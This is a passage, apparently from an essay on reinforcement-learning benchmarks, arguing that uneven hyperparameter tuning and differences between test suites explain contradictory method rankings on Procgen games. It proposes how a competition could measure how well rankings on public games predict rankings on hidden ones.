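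Uneven tuning can distort rankings as much as chance does, and more runs don't reduce its effect. The competition's PPO entries scored from 0.200 to 0.529, so a researcher could place PPO near the top or at the bottom of a table by choosing its settings. Uneven tuning is probably the best explanation for many contradictions between papers, especially when researchers tune their own methods more carefully than rival ones.

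Some disagreements follow a pattern that tuning doesn't obviously explain. Chen and colleagues' largest gains came in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, where rewards are frequent. They attribute the continued difficulty of Chaser, Heist and Maze to sparse rewards and the need to explore and plan ahead, although Chaser fits this explanation poorly because it gives a small reward for every orb. If a suite consists mostly of one kind of game, its average score measures both generalization and the other abilities those games require. That score is useful as long as the suite's designers state what those abilities are.

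There may be no single ability $\theta_m$. Ko and Ok's experiments on modified Procgen games support this, because training with recolored screens helped on new backgrounds but not on new layouts, while random cropping did the reverse. Both results came from the same suite and the same researchers. Which method generalizes better depends on what changes, so a suite that mainly varies artwork and one that mainly varies layouts could both be valid and still rank the two methods in opposite orders.

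To separate these explanations, a study would have to tune the same methods equally on several suites, repeat each ranking with new training runs, and score each kind of change separately. Training ten methods five times on every Procgen game in easy mode would take about 100 days on one graphics processor, not counting tuning or a second suite. A competition can divide the work of tuning among its entrants. If its organizers also ranked the entrants separately on public and hidden games, they could measure how well the ranking on one set predicts the ranking on the other without training extra agents.
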